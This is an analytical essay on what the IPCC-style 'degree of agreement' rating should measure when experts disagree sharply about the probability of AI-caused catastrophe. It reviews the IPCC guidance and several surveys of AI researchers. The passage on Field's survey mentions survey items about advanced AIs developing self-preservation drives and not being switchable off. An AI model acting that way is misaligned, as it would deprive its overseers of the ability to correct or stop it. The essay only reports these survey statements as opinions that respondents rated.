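# What "agreement" should measure in IPCC-style ratings when experts on AI catastrophe are polarized

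## How the IPCC rates evidence and agreement, and what it leaves undefined

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. Its authors attach short verbal ratings to their main findings so that readers can tell settled results from tentative ones. One of these ratings is the "degree of agreement", which authors score as low, medium or high. The scheme is an obvious model for summarizing expert opinion on other contested risks, including the highly contested risk of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI).

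Suppose a panel of twenty specialists estimates the probability of AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Ten put it near 0.1% and the other ten near 25%, and an assessor has to rate their agreement as low, medium or high. A rating of "low" would not distinguish this panel from one whose estimates were scattered evenly between those two figures, and it would hide the fact that each half is nearly unanimous. Reporting the mean wouldn't help either, because it is about 12.5%, which nobody on the panel believes. This panel is invented, but some experts on AI do give estimates close to zero, while others give estimates in the tens of percent.

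Which word is right depends on what the agreement rating measures, and the IPCC has been surprisingly vague about that.

A scientific assessment reviews existing research rather than adding to it. Its authors judge how well the studies on a subject support particular conclusions and report the result to decision-makers. The IPCC's fifth report had more than 800 lead authors and review editors, and an even larger number of contributors and reviewers (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill 2017, *Climate Change Assessments*). Governments and observer organizations nominate the lead authors, and the elected scientists who run the IPCC's three working groups choose among the nominees, according to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing paper for a workshop on assessment methods. A report takes three to four years. Outside experts comment on two drafts, governments comment from the second onward,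 and delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The authors make the initial ratings, so they have to judge the state of a whole field to which they belong.

### The scales of 2010

The current scheme came out of a meeting at Stanford in July 2010. Until then, the three working groups had rated uncertainty differently. The physical science group mostly used probabilities, the group on cutting emissions used only verbal ratings of evidence and agreement, and the group on impacts combined probabilities with a separate confidence scale. The four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave all three a common procedure.

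IPCC authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type (a theory, a set of measurements, a model, an expert's judgement), amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high. Mastrandrea and colleagues draw the nine combinations as a square grid, with evidence along the bottom and agreement up the side, from "low agreement, limited evidence" in the bottom left corner to "high agreement, robust evidence" in the top right.

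A position on the grid then guides the choice of a confidence level, of which there are five, from very low to very high. Confidence rises towards the top right, but no formula connects the two, and Mastrandrea and colleagues allow different confidence levels for the same pair of ratings. In the weakest corner authors print the pair and leave confidence out. Confidence in this scheme is a verbal judgement about whether a finding is valid, and authors and readers are not supposed to treat it as a probability. (In the previous round of guidance the confidence levels did have numbers attached. The 2010 group took them off.)

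The IPCC rates probability on a separate scale, called likelihood. Authors can base a likelihood on statistics, model runs or a formal survey of expert opinion, and they can combine it with a confidence level. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier 2023) gives an example from the fifth report, on how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. The report called a value between 1.5°C and 4.5°C "likely", with high confidence, and a value above 6°C "very unlikely", with only medium confidence. The confidence level describes how much support there is for each stated probability.

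The official likelihood terms overlap, which matters a good deal for a divided panel. Here they are next to the panel's two estimates.

| Likelihood term | Probability | Covers 0.1%? | Covers 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | No | No |
| Very likely | 90–100% | No | No |
| Likely | 66–100% | No | No |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | No | No |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Yes | Yes |
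| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Yes | No |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Yes | No |

All twenty specialists can endorse the sentence "AI catastrophe is unlikely", but only ten can endorse "AI catastrophe is exceptionally unlikely". The same opinions therefore produce complete agreement on one finding and an even split on the other. An agreement rating applies to a particular sentence rather than a topic, so the choice of wording partly determines the rating. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to avoid findings so general that they lose substantive meaning. "Unlikely" is arguably too general here, because the two halves of the panel would presumably want governments to respond to the risk very differently.

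### A rating without a definition

Mastrandrea and colleagues do not define agreement in their four-page document. They list its three values, ask authors to describe in the chapter the evidence and reasoning behind their ratings (a "traceable account"), and then discuss confidence.

It is odd that the 2010 note doesn't define agreement, because the guidance for the fourth report, finished in 2005, did. It defined agreement as "the level of concurrence in the literature" on a finding, according to the working group co-chairs' annex to the 2010 note, *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (posted in 2017). That definition leaves plenty open, but an assessor using it would at least know to look at published studies.

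Philosophers of science have examined agreement as a component of IPCC confidence ratings, and Staley and Rehg (2017) devote a whole article to it, *"Agreement" in the IPCC Confidence Measure*. Harris (2021), in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, calls the division of confidence into evidence and agreement a "puzzling bifurcation" and lists it as one of two main conceptual problems in the IPCC's treatment of uncertainty. The other is that confidence and likelihood have no clear interpretation that fits the way the IPCC tells its authors to use them.

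In the absence of a definition, people who explain the scheme have supplied their own, and they have not supplied the same one.

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill first describe agreement as a relation between sources of evidence. In their summary of the procedure, an author team assesses how much evidence there is and then how well the different sources agree. The team doesn't need to poll scientists. If measurements of recent warming, computer models and reconstructions of ancient climates all support the same figure, agreement is high, whatever individual researchers think.

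Later in the same paper, they use "agreement" in a different sense, as a relation between people. They imagine coin experts who must each state the probability that the next toss will land heads. In one version, every expert answers one half. In the other, half the experts answer zero and half answer one. A decision maker who must name a single number might say one half in both cases, but Bradley, Helgeson and Hill find it reasonable for her to have more confidence in that number when the experts are united. The divided group is an extreme version of the AI panel, because its average answer is one half even though no expert gave that answer.

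If agreement means agreement among people, the rating depends on which people are counted. O'Reilly (2022), in *Uncertainty*, a chapter on the history of the IPCC's scales, describes the rating as expert agreement about the evidence. The most readily available experts are the IPCC authors themselves, who debate each finding in a chapter team and then issue a collective judgement. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn these teams about converging too quickly on a shared view, but their text does not stop a team from recording its own internal disagreement as "low agreement".

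Members of the group that drafted the note have since explained that agreement was meant to track consensus across the scientific community on a topic, not just across an author team. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed IPCC authors from different disciplines about how they understood the official terms. They take roughly the same view of agreement, describing confidence levels as covering the quality of evidence and "scientific agreement". Consensus among scientists can differ from the match between sources of evidence that Bradley, Helgeson and Hill start from. Much of a profession may remain unconvinced even when several lines of evidence point the same way, and scientists may agree on something that hardly anyone has studied.

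The agreement rating for the panel of twenty depends on which reading the assessor uses. If agreement means agreement between sources of evidence, she would set aside the twenty estimates and ask whether, for example, theoretical arguments about advanced AI and experiments on existing systems support the same conclusion. If the twenty wrote the assessment and the rating records their views, agreement is low on any finding that separates 0.1% from 25%. If the rating is supposed to describe the scientific community, it depends mostly on the views of experts outside the panel, because an even split within the panel may show only that the organizers invited equal numbers from each side.

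### Counting consistency twice

Another problem with reading agreement as a match between sources of evidence is that the evidence rating already includes consistency, so the same fact can count toward both ratings.

Suppose an author team has twelve decent studies of a question, and all twelve point the same way. The team rates the evidence as robust, partly because it is consistent, and rates agreement as high because the studies agree. If six of the studies pointed the other way, the team would lower the evidence rating to medium because the results were inconsistent, and the agreement rating to low because the studies disagreed. The same split would have lowered both ratings, but a reader who saw "medium evidence, low agreement" would naturally take these for two separate weaknesses.

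The overlap appears to be a by-product of the 2010 revision. Under the 2005 guidance, authors rated evidence by its amount and agreement by concurrence in the literature. The number of studies did not depend on whether they concurred, so the two ratings could vary independently. The 2010 revision added quality and consistency to the criteria for evidence, which was sensible taken alone, but it kept the agreement rating while dropping its definition.

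Bradley, Helgeson and Hill avoid the problem, perhaps unintentionally, by paraphrasing the evidence rating as the quantity, quality and variety of evidence and leaving consistency to the agreement rating. This departs from the text that IPCC authors have to follow, which puts consistency under evidence.

The grid gives a decent reason to think that agreement must mean something other than consistency. Its bottom right corner is labelled "low agreement, robust evidence". Mastrandrea and colleagues generally count evidence as strongest when several good, independent lines of it point the same way. If agreement just meant that these lines match, the label would be close to a contradiction. It makes sense if the disagreement is between people, who can draw different conclusions from the same consistent evidence. The opposite corner, "high agreement, limited evidence", would then describe a field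 whose experts agree on the basis of little evidence. Harris, in the later paper *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, describes evidence and agreement as "two independent dimensions". They can be independent only if agreement measures something that the evidence rating doesn't.

The drafters have an answer to the charge of double counting. They pointed out afterwards that agreement is not equivalent to consistency, because evidence can be consistent and still poor. Five weak studies with the same flaw may all reach the same result without persuading anyone. They are right that the two ideas differ. But in their account, whether consistent evidence goes along with high agreement depends on other aspects of the evidence, such as its amount and quality, which are also part of the evidence rating. The two ratings therefore still overlap, through amount and quality rather than consistency.

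Some overlap between the evidence and agreement ratings is probably unavoidable. Experts base their opinions on evidence, so where the evidence is strong they will tend to agree, and the agreement rating will mostly repeat the evidence rating. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill defend putting both under the single heading of confidence. They grant that the weight of evidence and the agreement of experts are distinct notions with largely separate literatures, but argue that the two play analogous roles in guiding a decision. That seems fair as far as it goes. But the overlap suggests that an agreement rating is most useful when people who have seen much the same evidence weigh it differently, because they started from different assumptions or trust different methods. A panel split between 0.1% and 25% may well be such a case. If so, the panel's rating would depend mostly on agreement, the vaguest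 part of the IPCC's scheme.

### What later reports changed

The IPCC still refers its authors to the 2010 note for the details of the framework, and they used it for the sixth report, published between 2021 and 2023. In *Confident, likely, or both*, Janzwood (2020) studied the wording of three special reports published between the fifth and sixth reports. Janzwood noted that the framework had not been updated since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were unclear.

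The IPCC's sixth-cycle glossaries include an entry for agreement. The *Glossary* (2019) describes it as agreement "within the scientific body of knowledge" on a particular finding, which authors assess from multiple lines of evidence and express in words. The same sentence appears in the glossary of the special report on 1.5°C of warming and in the sixth report's volume on cutting emissions.

This definition rules out the author team as the thing to be measured but settles little else. A "body of knowledge" could be the published papers or the considered views of the people who wrote them, and the entry gives no method for counting either and no line between low and medium agreement. Its examples of lines of evidence are mechanistic understanding, theory, data, models and expert judgement. Mastrandrea and colleagues had used the same five, in the same order, to illustrate what goes into the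 evidence rating. The official definition therefore moves agreement back towards the consistency of evidence, although the drafters had said the two were different.

Work on the seventh report has begun, and the wording may change again. The February 2026 briefing paper, written by the workshop's steering committee, uses the phrase "the degree of agreement in the literature", which is close to the 2005 wording, and cites the 2010 note as its source. The IPCC has not endorsed the paper. However, the IPCC's procedures are due for a review, and one aim of the workshop was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen assessments of uncertainty.

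*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) already makes a proposal along these lines. The group, which includes Mastrandrea, observes that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement when they should come from a transparent process that others could repeat. They want authors to derive these statements from systematic reviews, in which researchers collect and combine studies by explicit rules. Their method is for evaluating climate policies that have already run and have measurable results. Nobody can evaluate an AI catastrophe afterwards to improve the estimates, so an assessment of that risk can't simply adopt this method.

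### Split opinion and three candidates for "agreement"

The panel of twenty's estimates are *bimodal*, meaning that they cluster around two separate values with few between them. An assessor can check for this with a simple chart of the answers. A field is *polarized* when it splits into groups that are each fairly united and far apart from one another. To establish polarization, the assessor also has to know which experts belong to which group. If the ten low estimates come from people with one kind of training and the ten high ones from people with another, the panel is polarized by training. If each kind of training supplies five low estimates and five high ones, the chart looks the same, but training explains none of the division and the assessor has to look for its source elsewhere.

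A panel can disagree widely without either of these. Twenty estimates spread evenly from 0.1% to 25% cover the same range with no peaks or camps. One good experiment might change such a panel's estimates a lot, whereas two united camps may each have an explanation ready for whatever the result is. An assessor who can only choose between "low", "medium" and "high" would probably rate agreement as low for both panels.

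The competing readings leave three serious candidates for what the rating should measure when experts are this divided. *Author agreement* is agreement among the people who write the assessment. The 2010 note's drafters rejected this meaning, but it is the kind of agreement that authors can observe most directly. *Literature agreement* is agreement among the published studies under review, which was the official meaning in 2005 and may be again. *Community agreement* is agreement between groups of researchers who differ in training, methods or starting assumptions. This is a stricter standard than the drafters' consensus across the scientific community, because a simple headcount can show high agreement when one group is much larger than the other. If ninety researchers from one tradition answer 0.1% and ten from another answer 25%, nine in ten agree, even though the two traditions are as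 far apart as they were on the panel of twenty.

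## How far AI experts are divided on catastrophe

The most awkward feature of the invented panel of twenty is that no estimates fall between 0.1% and 25%. An assessor should check whether real experts leave the same gap before rating anything. Several groups have surveyed AI researchers about catastrophe, but much of the apparent disagreement arises because the surveys recruited different people and asked different questions.

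Many of the numbers the public hears come from well-known individuals. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) collected several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the field's pioneers, thinks it "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, says 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN that people who give such numbers are just making "a wild guess". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* added another estimate the same month. Journalists quote these people because they are prominent or hold striking views, so their estimates are not a reliable measure of how opinion is spread across the field. Still, most of the figures fall between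 10% and 25%, so this group looks less split into two camps than Yampolskiy and LeCun alone would suggest.

### The AI Impacts survey

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the largest survey so far to ask researchers for probabilities of catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account. The group emailed everyone it could find who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, offering $50 and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of about 18,500 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

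Respondents answered two questions on catastrophe. In one, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the other, they gave a single probability. AI Impacts randomly assigned three versions of this second question. The basic version asked how probable it was that "future AI advances" would cause either human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added "within the next 100 years" to the basic wording.

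| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, one of five | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Catastrophe from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Catastrophe from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Catastrophe from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are roughly two to three times the medians because a minority of high answers pulls them up. For the basic version, Grace and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the same paper reports a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, with the middle half of answers spanning 19 points. Since the median is 5%, the bottom of that middle half must lie between 0% and 5%, and the top between 19% and 24%. So about a quarter of these researchers gave a probability of around 20% or more.

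As a group, the researchers answered the two versions inconsistently. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe (people could also use it to cause one deliberately), so the control version describes a narrower event than the basic version and should not get a higher probability. Yet the median was 10% for the control version and 5% for the basic version, both in this survey and in the 2022 survey. Respondents were assigned a version at random, so the most likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes a catastrophe easier to imagine.

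An assessor who looked only at the medians would overestimate this effect, because the two groups' answers were very similar. In the basic version, the median of 5% means that at least half of the answers were 5% or lower, and 47% were 10% or higher, so at most about 3% of respondents can have answered between 5% and 10%. People like round numbers, and when answers cluster at 5% and 10% with almost none in between, the median can only jump from one to the other. Here, an increase from 47% to 51% in the share answering 10% or more was enough to double the median.

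The five-outcome question seems to have had the opposite effect. Its mean was the lowest of the four, though it might have been expected to draw higher answers, since extinction counts as an extremely bad outcome and the respondents were assuming that the machines would exist. Presumably people who must divide 100 points among five outcomes give the last one fewer points than they would if asked about it alone. Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is fair for the typical respondent. But the high answers shift a good deal with the format, and they matter most for judging whether experts fall into two camps.

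Karger and colleagues found a far larger wording effect in 2023. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers reacted the same way, their median answer of 5% might stand for a tiny probability. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025) that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who wants to enter a whole number, would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. That is a good defence of the median, but it helps less at the bottom of the scale, where Grace herself suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% stand for small fractions of a percent. The survey therefore can't reliably separate a researcher who believes 0.1% from one who believes 1%.

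In AI Impacts' surveys, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016 and 2022, and still 5% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. These results don't show what experts think in late 2026. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still listed the results as "coming soon".

### Why 3% and 5% can both be true

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey, produced a very different number. Instead of requesting a probability, it asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank box. The team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys, about 4% of those invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6% is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey. They sorted 3,718 answers by hand into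 about fifty categories.

Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers. Respondents described their worries in free text, so there is no median or mean, but no single worry dominated. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues present the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the prominence of that risk in the media and in policy.

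The 3% for existential risk depends partly on how the coders categorized the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One answer could receive up to three codes, so the categories may overlap, but together with existential risk they cover at most 12% of the answers. AI Impacts counted permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe, so a fair comparison would use a figure somewhere between 3% and 12%. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who says she was the survey's main coder, concedes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about control or alignment.

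This 3% can't be compared directly with the AI Impacts median of 5%, because the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is the probability given by the middle respondent. Suppose all 100 researchers in a department put the chance of AI catastrophe at exactly 5% and are nearly certain that AI will spread misinformation and destroy some jobs. When asked for their single biggest worry, 97 might name one of the near-certain harms and three might name extinction, because it would be so much worse. The median would then be 5% and the share naming extinction would be 3%, even though everyone agrees on the probability. Conversely, a researcher who puts the chance at 0.5% may still worry about extinction more than anything else.

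The AI Impacts respondents, whose median was 5%, had much the same everyday priorities as the London sample. In the same 2023 survey, some of them rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A scenario in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe ranked lower.

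O'Donovan and colleagues did find one clear division, over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. About half of their respondents (51%) agreed that it is, and 24% disagreed. The researchers didn't define AGI, but the term usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Someone who doubts that such systems are coming has little reason to fear them, so some of the disagreement about catastrophe is probably disagreement about how far AI will develop.

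### Two outlooks and a summit

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that AI experts cluster into two outlooks. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading AI conference, and 111 took part, a response rate of about 10%. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Although "P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of AI catastrophe, the published analysis contains no probabilities and so no median or mean estimate.

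People who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that we can always turn misbehaving AIs off and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Field calls this outlook "AI as controllable tool". People who agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation also tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, an outlook Field calls "AI as uncontrollable agent".

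However, these are clusters of statements, and they would appear even if the respondents formed a single group with most people in the middle. Many of Field's respondents agreed with statements from both outlooks. Field reports that 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both statements, unless different people skipped each one.

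Views differed more by profession. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. This is the widest gap in Field's results, but the safety group was tiny. All nine of its published averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people gave these ratings. Field also found most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship programme, which may partly explain the gap.

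Field also found that people less familiar with the safety literature were less concerned, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the link is weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

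The highest estimates from any group of specialists come from a February 2026 survey of people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. The organizers asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" and published results for the 59 respondents who consented. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Answers were most common between 20% and 29%, with a smaller cluster at 50% or above, and nine people gave 70% or more.

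This question does not mention AI. Given the audience, AI presumably accounts for most of the 25%, but one respondent attributed most of their estimate to indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. The organizers acknowledge that the respondents are an unusual group. People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of it, and invitations to such a summit select for people who are concerned.

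There is less evidence from later in 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only about 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Concern may well have grown, but these results don't show how far estimates of the probability of catastrophe have moved, because both questions were about the pace of development. The surveys also differ in wording and probably in who answered.

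### Objections to the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, 2024) that many of them take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will arrive, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before answering. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey does not specify how extinction would happen.

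Dietterich is right that the five-outcome question contains that assumption. But the three versions of the extinction question don't, and they drew higher average answers, so the assumption can't have produced the alarming figures. Van Erven's complaint is stronger against the basic version. The control version names a mechanism, at least loosely, and the researchers who saw it gave even higher estimates. This doesn't show that the estimates are reliable, and Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting.

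The London team, O'Donovan and colleagues, objects to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hide the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts replies that every AI policy already relies on some guess about the future, so it is better to make well-informed people's guesses public. The results also refute the once common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The London team seems only half right about diversity. A headline that gives just the median does hide it, but the individual answers range from close to zero to well over 20%, and it is hard to see how a question about people's single biggest worry could have revealed that spread.

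The remaining objection is that the respondents may not be representative. About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts could reach did not take part, and if worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate their share. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was invited but did not take part because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that the sample leans towards junior people, and notes that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences.

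Grace and colleagues looked up public details of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Highly cited researchers, women and people in industry were underrepresented among respondents. Seniority seems to matter little, because 56% of respondents with more than 10,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all respondents. But citations are only a proxy, because public details don't show what non-respondents think about catastrophe.

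A better check uses the respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI. Worry about extinction is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, yet their median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for everyone. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%. (The paper's appendix is confusing on how far these groups differ on the five-outcome question. One table has 71% of those who had thought a lot putting an extremely bad outcome above 10%, while another gives people who had "thought more" a median of 5%. Both can't be true of the same people.)

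This check addresses the over-representation of worried respondents, but not sceptics who refuse on principle, as Dietterich did. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that people who decline because of their opinions might make up 10% of non-respondents, though Grace thinks this unlikely. If the figure is right, they would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered 0%, the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance would fall from 58% to about 53%. The median would stay at 5%, but the survey would have missed a cluster of answers at zero.

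### One peak, two peaks or two guest lists

Experts could appear split for at least three reasons. A single sample may have two real peaks, as the panel of twenty did. A sample may instead have one long-tailed distribution, in which most answers are low, a minority are much higher, and clusters at round numbers look like peaks. Or researchers may have sampled different circles, each with its own typical answer, so that the gap appears only when the samples are compared.

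The published shares for the AI Impacts five-outcome question allow a rough test. The bands in this table have different widths, so the last column divides each share by the width of its band.

| Probability of an extremely bad outcome | Share of respondents | Share per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 42% | 8.4 |
| 5% to just under 10% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 10% to just under 25% | 28% | 1.9 |
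| 25% to 100% | 10% | 0.1 |

On the panel of twenty, half of the answers would fall in the top row, half in the bottom row and none between. In the real sample, nearly half fall in the two middle rows, and the density drops steadily from top to bottom, as it does in a distribution with a single peak and a long tail. The narrow gap between 5% and 10% in the answers to the basic extinction question comes from rounding and doesn't separate two camps. Rounding may also partly explain the cluster from 50% upwards among the summit attendees, since some people write 50% when they mean that they have no idea.

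In the AI Impacts survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least 5%. A yes-or-no question hides this overlap because it makes any spread of opinion look like two camps. In 2022, for example, another team asked language-processing researchers whether it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed while 64% disagreed, according to Grace and colleagues.

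The answers could have a second peak close to zero that the table doesn't show. Its top row combines answers from 0% to just under 5%, which is a wide range in odds. The odds at 4% are about forty times the odds at 0.1%, and multiplying the odds by forty again gives a probability of about 63%. The row could include a group of firm sceptics at 0.1%, and other sceptics may have refused to answer. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so anyone can run a formal test for two peaks, but no test can separate respondents who held different views and rounded to the same number.

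Recruitment explains the most visible gap. The median was 5% for researchers whom AI Impacts found through their publications and 25% for people on the guest list of a summit about existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even higher figure, a mean of 50.5%, for an audience at Harvard University before the event began. The question was close to the basic AI Impacts version, which had drawn 16.2%. The dates and answer formats differed too, but people who choose to attend an evening event on AI risk are not a random sample. Selection can also lower estimates. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, against 3% for AI experts.

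An organizer could therefore produce a two-peaked panel by inviting equal numbers of summit attendees and superforecasters. If she instead pooled the 59 summit attendees with the 1,321 researchers who answered the basic AI Impacts question, the attendees would make up about 4% of the total and would blend into the long tail, which already contains some 330 researchers who gave roughly 20% or more.

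The evidence is consistent with a long tail of answers within the broad research community, with clusters at round numbers, and with different typical answers in groups selected for concern or forecasting skill. There is little support for two real peaks within a single sample. The broad community and the safety leaders are not polarized against each other either, because neither group is united. The leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the lowest equalled the median for AI researchers.

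The agreement rating therefore depends even more on which sentence is rated than it did with the panel of twenty. About 90% of the AI Impacts respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 25%, but only 42% put it below 5%. An assessor could accurately report high agreement that the chance is below 25% and an almost even split on whether it is below 5%.

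## Agreement among the authors of an assessment

Once the sentence is settled, an assessor still has to decide whose agreement with it to rate. The assessment's own authors are the easiest people to ask, because there are few of them, they have read the evidence, and they have to settle on a wording anyway. A chair could quickly ask ten authors for a show of hands on "the chance of AI catastrophe is below 5%". But the result would depend on who appointed the ten, how they had discussed the question and what they counted as agreeing, and readers of the finished text usually learn little about this.

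### How a team arrives at one view

Mastrandrea and colleagues advise each IPCC chapter team to work out early where it may need to describe a range of views and where it may need a finding that represents a collective view. They also advise the team to agree on a balanced, moderated process for this before a specific dispute arises. A team that waits until then can pick whichever format is more comfortable. Ten authors split between 0.1% and 25% could accurately write either "our estimates range from 0.1% to 25%" or "we judge AI catastrophe unlikely", but only the first would alert readers to the split.

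Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view once someone has expressed it, and then become overconfident in it. People also stay too close to figures from earlier drafts. One possible precaution is for each author to write down an individual judgement of the uncertainty before the group talks. Otherwise, the team may give important views too little attention and end up with uncertainty ranges that are too narrow. Authors should also notice when discussion is shifting individual views, and leave time to review the changes.

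Suppose five authors arrive believing the probability of AI catastrophe is 0.1% and five believing it is 25%. The chair opens by suggesting 5%, and by evening all ten are between 3% and 8%. They may have moved because each side had evidence the other lacked, or because nobody wanted to argue with the chair, and the final figures would look the same either way. Estimates written down before the discussion wouldn't show which reason was right, but they would show that the authors had moved a long way. However, the 2010 note doesn't ask teams to publish those first estimates, so readers would see at most the final figures.

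Even sincere agreement may involve fewer separate judgements than there are authors. Drouet, Andler and colleagues (2021), in *Expert reports by large multidisciplinary groups*, point out that members of multidisciplinary teams often depend on colleagues' work that they could not do themselves or fully assess. They think the IPCC's division of labour and review process handle this fairly well, which may be right if the aim is an accurate report. This dependence is a bigger problem when agreement is measured by counting authors. If two of ten authors understand the experiments behind a finding and the other eight trust them, all ten can honestly agree, but the team has made only two informed judgements.

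### When agreement means that nobody objected

Beatty's *Consensus*, a conference paper on the IPCC, argues that the IPCC treats a text as having consensus when nobody openly objects to it. The word "consensus" suggests more than that, namely that everyone, or nearly everyone, shares a view. Beatty objects that the IPCC's procedure doesn't show how far individual members agree or disagree.

A team can record a consensus even when its members disagree, because dissenters may not speak up. Suppose five members of a team of ten disagree with a sentence, and each has a 30% chance of saying so, independently of the others. The chance that all five stay quiet is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so roughly one evenly split team in six would record a consensus. With only two dissenters, the chance rises to 49%. The 30% is invented, and real authors influence each other. One objection may encourage more, but if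 nobody wants to go first, silence may be more likely than this calculation suggests.

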